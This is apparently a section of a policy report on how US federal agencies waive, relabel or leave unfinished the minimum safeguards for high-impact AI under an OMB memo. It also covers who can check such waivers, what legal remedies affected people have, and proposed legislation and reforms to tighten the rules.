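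The argument applies only partly to OMB's memo. OMB can amend its own rules, so it doesn't need waivers to get around a deadlock in Congress. The Department of Education also judged requests from states, whereas chief AI officers judge requests from their own agencies. But a waiver power can make a strict rule easier to adopt, because agencies will object less if they know they can get a waiver in unusual cases. The school waivers are also a warning, because they became nearly universal when few could meet a requirement by a firm deadline. The April 2026 deadline could have had a similar effect, but so far it hasn't visibly done so.

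In 2017, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, advised agencies to set standards for granting waivers and exemptions, explain their decisions publicly and consider changing a rule that they keep waiving. The advice covers waivers that regulators give to the people and companies they regulate, not waivers that an agency gives itself. But it suggests that frequent AI waivers could also be a sign that a requirement needs redesigning, as might be the case if twenty agencies waived independent review because they couldn't find qualified reviewers.

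Many requirements in earlier AI mandates apparently went unmet without anyone needing to waive them, well before the current push for speed. The finding that researchers could verify fewer than 40% of required actions comes from a 2023 study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford. Langevin calls it a study of Biden-era practices, but it examined two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020, all from President Trump's first term. Agencies and the White House may have carried out some of the remaining actions without publishing evidence.

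Compliance has improved since then. Stanford HAI found that 86% of the largest agencies had submitted a compliance plan under Young's memo or declared that they didn't use AI. Only 12% of the agencies covered by a 2019 order had published the plans it required. The percentages cover different groups of agencies, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real change. The 40% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to the 2025 memo.

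Publishing a plan is much easier than testing a system, though. Of the 42 agencies that had filed plans, 25 said they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how they were implementing safeguards for it.

### Why pressure favors quieter routes

A waiver is easy to issue by government standards, because the officer needs nobody's permission. But it leaves a public record, so an inspector general or a reporter can ask why a particular official allowed a system to run without a particular safeguard.

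An agency attracts less attention if it relabels a system as not high-impact, or leaves a safeguard unfinished, than if it waives the safeguard. OMB is not publicly known to have punished an agency for either. Officials who want to launch quickly would therefore usually do one of these instead of using a waiver, if they could make it look plausible.

The best evidence on relabeling comes from Das and colleagues, who matched entries for the same AI systems across years. They found 272 uses that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and listed again in 2025. Agencies no longer labeled 44 of these, about one in six, as high-impact. They still had to give a reason for 16 of the 44, because those uses remained on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. They labeled the other 28 simply "not high-impact", which requires no explanation in the inventory, and 18 of those entries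 included none.

When agencies did give reasons, the reasons were often generic. The 2025 inventories contain 109 written justifications for treating a presumed high-impact use as not high-impact, but only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its uses, stating only that the AI didn't meet the definition.

One of those uses was LexisNexis Accurint, which Justice had classified as rights-impacting in 2024. The department described the tool's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025. It left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025. Justice also had two entries for PATTERN, a tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

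Das and colleagues studied public entries, so they can't tell why officials changed a label. The definition changed between the two inventories, and some of the old labels may have been too cautious. Most of the matched uses, 228 of the 272, stayed in the stricter category. Speed may have had nothing to do with many of the other 44, but the changes show how easily an agency under pressure could remove a system from the rules.

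An agency can also keep the high-impact label and do little about the safeguards without needing a waiver. Many Justice entries answer questions about the safeguards by saying that "the case owner relied on DOJ AI governance practices", without explaining what anyone did or found. The department may have done careful work that it didn't describe, or only enough to fill in the form, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

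Some teams may ignore the rules altogether. In April 2025 Anex-Ries, citing recent reporting, told MeriTalk that AI use by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, might not comply with many of the core safeguards. The memo was days old and agencies had a year to meet its requirements, so DOGE hadn't missed the new deadline. Still, a team with strong political backing and an urgent task seems especially unlikely to stop and request a waiver.

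Pressure for speed is therefore more likely to lead to doubtful labels, thin paperwork and unfinished safeguards than to many waivers. The low number of waivers so far fits this, though part of the reason is probably that agencies are complying with the safeguards.

Agencies would have more reason to use waivers if they could no longer avoid safeguards in other ways, for instance because OMB or an inspector general began checking how they labeled systems and whether they had finished the safeguards. More waivers could then be a sign of better enforcement. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers were "worth paying attention to" because they could indicate how risk management "is really going".

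## Who can check a waiver and how the rules could be tightened

An agency doesn't need outside permission to waive a safeguard, so any outside check comes after the chief AI officer has signed. Several bodies could examine a waiver, but few of them could make an agency change course:

| Who | What they can see | What they can order | Known action on AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | A report on each waiver, and determinations on request | No stated power to cancel a waiver, but it can rewrite the memo | No published review of a waiver |
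| Privacy and civil rights offices | What the agency shows them | Usually nothing | ICE and CBP privacy officers accepted old privacy documents for Mobile Fortify |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their agency's records | Nothing, but they can recommend changes | A 2026 finding on how the Small Business Administration classifies AI |
| GAO | Most agency records | Nothing, but it can recommend changes | Reviews of inventories, privacy guidance and AI purchases |
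| Congress | What agencies provide or a committee subpoenas | New laws and limits on spending | Letters about DOGE and Mobile Fortify |
| Courts | The evidence in a lawsuit | They can overturn an unlawful decision | No known ruling on a waiver |
| Journalists and advocacy groups | Published documents and released records | Nothing, but they can sue for records | FedScoop's survey and several records requests |

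None of these bodies is known to have overturned a waiver. Only one waiver is public in any detail, so they have had little to examine.

### Checks inside the executive branch

OMB is in the best position to check waivers, because agencies must send it their evidence. Vought also told agencies to be ready to report on their safeguards in "periodic accountability reviews". The memo doesn't set a schedule for these reviews, and no results are publicly known.

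OMB could probably get a waiver revoked even without an explicit power to cancel it. Agency heads answer to the president, and the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 lets OMB use the budget process to hold them accountable for how they manage information technology. But OMB is pushing agencies to adopt AI, so it may not want to intervene. Langevin adds that OMB may struggle to oversee agencies whose procedures differ widely.

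Privacy and civil rights officials may hear about a waiver through their agency's AI governance board. The 2025 memo also leaves intact any powers they have under other laws.

Homeland Security's revised directive no longer requires the chief privacy officer to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 still makes that officer responsible for assuring that technologies "sustain, and do not erode" privacy protections. The department can't waive that duty, because it comes from a statute. The officer can investigate and report directly to Congress, but has no general power to stop a project. In March 2025, the department announced deep cuts to its civil rights office, which probably left fewer people to raise objections.

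### Inspectors general and GAO

An inspector general can read the risk assessment behind a waiver and interview the people who wrote it. The Small Business Administration's inspector general has already looked at how that agency classifies its AI, and those classifications may matter more than its waivers. But the president can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. That could discourage others from criticizing a White House priority.

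GAO works for Congress, so it is more independent of the White House. It compared OMB's guidance, as of January 2026, with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in the use of AI, and found that the guidance did not fully address eight of them. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO recommended that OMB give agencies more advice on evaluating and auditing AI models, measuring their performance and covering AI in privacy impact assessments. This advice could improve waivers too, because an officer who waives a test still needs a way to judge the risk.

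In another 2026 review, GAO studied 13 AI purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and Veterans Affairs. The review focused on how agencies buy AI and share what they learn, and it isn't known to have audited a waiver.

Agencies can reject GAO's recommendations, and the effect of the ones they accept can be hard to measure. In December 2023 GAO recommended that OMB issue the AI guidance required by law. OMB did so three months later, but it had published a draft before GAO's report came out.

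### Congress, reporters and records requests

Any member of Congress can write to an agency, but the agency can ignore the letter. In April 2025 a group of House members wrote to the administration about DOGE's use of AI. The letter, published by Rep. Beyer's office, cited legal requirements on privacy and cybersecurity as well as OMB's 2024 AI memos. The legal requirements were the stronger basis, since OMB could replace its memos at any time. A committee can subpoena documents, but the majority party usually decides whether it does.

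Reporters have found out more about compliance than any published audit has. FedScoop discovered the Los Alamos waiver and several reclassified systems by reading inventories closely. Records requests can reveal what inventories leave out. Wilkinson reported that documents obtained by Democracy Forward, a legal group, showed Homeland Security had been working with the contractor CACI on a surveillance system since at least 2020.

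Anyone could use the Freedom of Information Act to request the risk assessment behind a waiver. The agency might withhold parts that reveal investigative techniques or internal deliberations, but the requester could then sue. Agencies generally have 20 working days to respond but often take much longer. A requester also has to know or suspect that the waiver exists.

### Whether an affected person can sue

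A person probably can't sue just because an agency violated Vought's memo or granted a bad waiver, since the memo creates no rights for the public. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge a final agency action that harms them. But in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A waiver changes what an agency must do before using AI, but it doesn't itself deny anyone a benefit.

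Challenging a decision that the AI influenced is usually easier than challenging the waiver itself. A court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence, although many benefit programs require people to use the agency's own appeals first. The waiver could help the person's case. Suppose an agency reported in its risk assessment that 40% of its fraud flags were wrong, then stopped payments without checking the flags. A claimant who obtained the assessment could argue that the agency had ignored a known problem.

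A claimant might also argue that agencies must obey their own rules. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that immigration officials had to follow their own regulations in a deportation case. That principle would be harder to apply to an OMB memo that disclaims any public rights, and harder still if the chief AI officer had granted a proper waiver, because the memo allows waivers.

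OMB states in Vought's memo that it wants the other provisions to stay in force if a court blocks one. Even a claimant who wins may gain little, because courts often send the case back to the agency, which can reach the same result with better reasons. The AI system may also keep running for everyone else.

### Laws that a waiver can't lift

Because a waiver lifts only OMB's requirements, several legal protections still apply:

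| Law | What the agency must still do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional due process | Give people notice and a fair chance to contest the loss of a benefit they are entitled to, or of their liberty | The hearing can sometimes come after the decision |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Give reasons and base its decision on evidence | Usually no money damages |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | Keep records accurate and complete enough to treat people fairly | Mainly protects citizens and permanent residents, and agencies can exempt many law enforcement records |
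| Anti-discrimination law | Avoid illegal discrimination in federal jobs and, on the basis of disability, in federal programs | Constitutional claims require proof of intent |

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. A high error rate in an AI system would therefore strengthen the case for having a person check each decision, even if the chief AI officer had waived human oversight.

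The Privacy Act has a rule for some computer matching programs, in which agencies compare sets of records to check who qualifies for benefits. An agency generally can't cut off a payment because of a match until it has verified the information and given the person a chance to respond. This rule would still apply under a waiver, but it usually doesn't cover a fraud model that uses only the agency's own records.

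Employment law also still applies after a waiver. President Trump has rejected disparate impact, but the Civil Rights Act still lets job applicants sue on that basis. However, if an agency waived testing of its hiring tool, an applicant might not have the figures to prove the claim.

The main weakness of relying on other laws is that a waiver can make people's legal rights harder to use, even if it leaves those rights intact. The minimum practices produce much of the evidence people need to use their rights, including error rates, impact assessments and records of human review.

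### The PREPARED for AI Act

The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Peters and Tillis introduced in June 2024, would have limited waivers by law. The version that a Senate committee approved that July kept OMB's two grounds but had stricter procedures:

- Only the agency head, or a deputy the head had designated, could grant a waiver.
- The agency had to give its reasons and a plan to comply.
- Congressional committees and OMB had to receive the waiver within 15 days.
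- OMB had to review whether the agency had granted it improperly.
- After one year, the agency had to comply or stop using the AI.

An agency could waive only the requirements that came before deployment, such as testing and staff training. It could not have waived ongoing monitoring.

The original bill let an agency renew a waiver every year but required every waiver to be in the national security interest. The committee removed the renewals and made national security a third ground that was sufficient by itself. This would have made waivers possible for ordinary benefits systems, but it would also have given law enforcement agencies a broad new argument for them.

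The bill had other gaps. It didn't specify what OMB could do about an improper waiver, and it kept the "principal basis" test. It required agencies to explain why they labeled a use high-risk, but not why they decided a use wasn't high-risk. The main check on doubtful labels would have been an annual GAO report on whether agencies were classifying their AI correctly.

In its report on the bill, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cited an Afghan refugee who was wrongly denied asylum because of an AI translation error. The committee's announcement, *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*, lists the Center for Democracy & Technology and IBM's federal business among the bill's supporters.

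Tillis is a Republican, but no Republican on the committee supported the bill. The vote was 8 to 3, and four more Republicans recorded their opposition by proxy. The bill reached the Senate calendar on 16 December 2024 and expired a few weeks later.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill's policy and reporting duties would cost $9 million over five years. Most of the $86 million total was for two new purchasing programs. The estimate doesn't list a separate cost for testing AI systems, which could be one of the larger expenses.

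### Bills in the current Congress

Three bills introduced in 2026 address some of the same problems, but none is known to have moved beyond its early stages. The broadest, the American Leadership in AI Act, combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). It was pending in the House Science Committee at its last recorded action.

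The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write minimum requirements for agencies' AI, except in national security systems. NIST would then send suitable standards to the Secretary of Commerce to issue formally. This would give some safeguards a firmer legal basis than a memo does. But the bill would also write into law the chief AI officer's two jobs, promoting AI and reviewing deployed systems for harm.

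A shorter House bill, H.R. 8819, would require agencies to use NIST's AI risk framework, which is otherwise voluntary. Its sponsors introduced it on 14 May, and it went to the Science Committee the same day, according to Congress Docket's *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026).

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act covers only the Defense Department, but it offers civilian agencies a model for leaving waiver decisions to the agency head. Among other limits, it would prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight and a written waiver that the Secretary of Defense could not delegate. Notice would follow within five days, but Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) warns that classified annexes could hide important details.

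### What January 2027 makes possible

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. The PREPARED for AI Act would need new sponsors, because its sponsors, Peters and Tillis, didn't run for reelection.

The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and which bills to consider. A Democrat will now replace Senator Rand Paul as chair of the Senate committee responsible for the PREPARED for AI Act. Paul, who voted against the bill, has held the post since January 2025.

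Congressional committees could subpoena waivers, determinations and the evidence behind them, or have GAO audit a sample. They could also call chief AI officers to testify. None of this requires the president's agreement, although agencies might resist and a court fight could take months.

Congress could tighten the rules through a new statute or by attaching conditions to an agency's money in a spending bill, such as a ban on spending on high-impact AI whose waiver has expired. Either bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

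### Ways to tighten the rules

OMB could make most of the proposed changes without Congress when it next updates the memo, probably in 2027 or 2028. The costs below are rough judgments, except where the text gives a calculation:

| Change | Gap it would close | Who has proposed or used something similar | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | A waiver can last indefinitely | The PREPARED for AI Act set a one-year limit | A fresh review each year |
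| Sign-off by an official with no duty to promote AI | The official who promotes AI also grants waivers | Tom Bowman criticized Homeland Security's lack of independent review | Days or weeks per waiver |
| OMB approval for the most serious uses | Nobody outside the agency has to agree | OMB decided on extensions in 2024 | More OMB staff and some delay |
| Substitute safeguards | An agency can drop a practice and put nothing in its place | OPM requires proposed mitigations | Depends on the substitute |
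| Prompt publication in a standard form | Summaries can be late or vague | Public commenters in 2023 suggested publishing waiver requests | A few hours per waiver |
| Equal scrutiny for determinations and pilots | Agencies can avoid safeguards without a waiver | The 2024 memo had stricter rules for determinations | The most staff time overall |

If waivers expired automatically, an officer would have to justify each one again instead of just signing a list. The fixed cutoff in the PREPARED for AI Act wouldn't suit waivers whose reasons are permanent, so it would be better to renew those based on new evidence.

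The bill also moved the decision up to the agency head, who is more senior but not necessarily independent. An agency head may feel even more pressure than the chief AI officer to show progress on AI. A privacy officer or general counsel serving as a second reviewer would have less reason to favor a launch, though both still work for the agency. In an emergency, the chief AI officer could grant a 30-day waiver while the second reviewer examined it.

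Requiring OMB to approve waivers would provide a check from outside the agency. OMB handled extensions for 206 uses in 2024, so it could probably manage a small number of waivers for systems used in areas such as face recognition or detention decisions. It would need technical staff to review them well, and its interest in rapid AI adoption could influence its decisions.

Requiring agencies to put a substitute in place of the waived safeguard would probably do the most to protect people while a waiver lasts. The substitute could be Amos Toh's short impact assessment before launch or a limited rollout. Either would take much less staff time than fixing thousands of wrong decisions.

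Publishing waiver details would take little extra work, because agencies already have to fill in a form on each waiver for OMB. They could publish a version of that form on the same day, leaving out anything the law protects. The public version should include the waived practice, its substitute, the expiry date and roughly how many people the system affects.

Stricter waiver rules could backfire if OMB did not also tighten the rules for determinations and pilots, because agencies would have even more reason to relabel a system as not high-impact or call it a trial. OMB could restore the 2024 requirement that the chief AI officer approve each determination on the basis of a risk assessment. An independent official could then review the determination. For pilots, OMB could limit their length and the number of people affected, and require agencies to publish the certification.

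If checking a determination took 20 hours, checking all 110 from the 2025 inventories would take 2,200 hours, or about one person's full-time work for a year. That is little work for the whole government, but it would fall unevenly, since the Justice Department alone accounts for about 30 of the determinations. Langevin argues that compliance plans will fail without enough money, staff and political support, and the same is true of these reviews. A reviewer with too little time or expertise could approve a weak justification.
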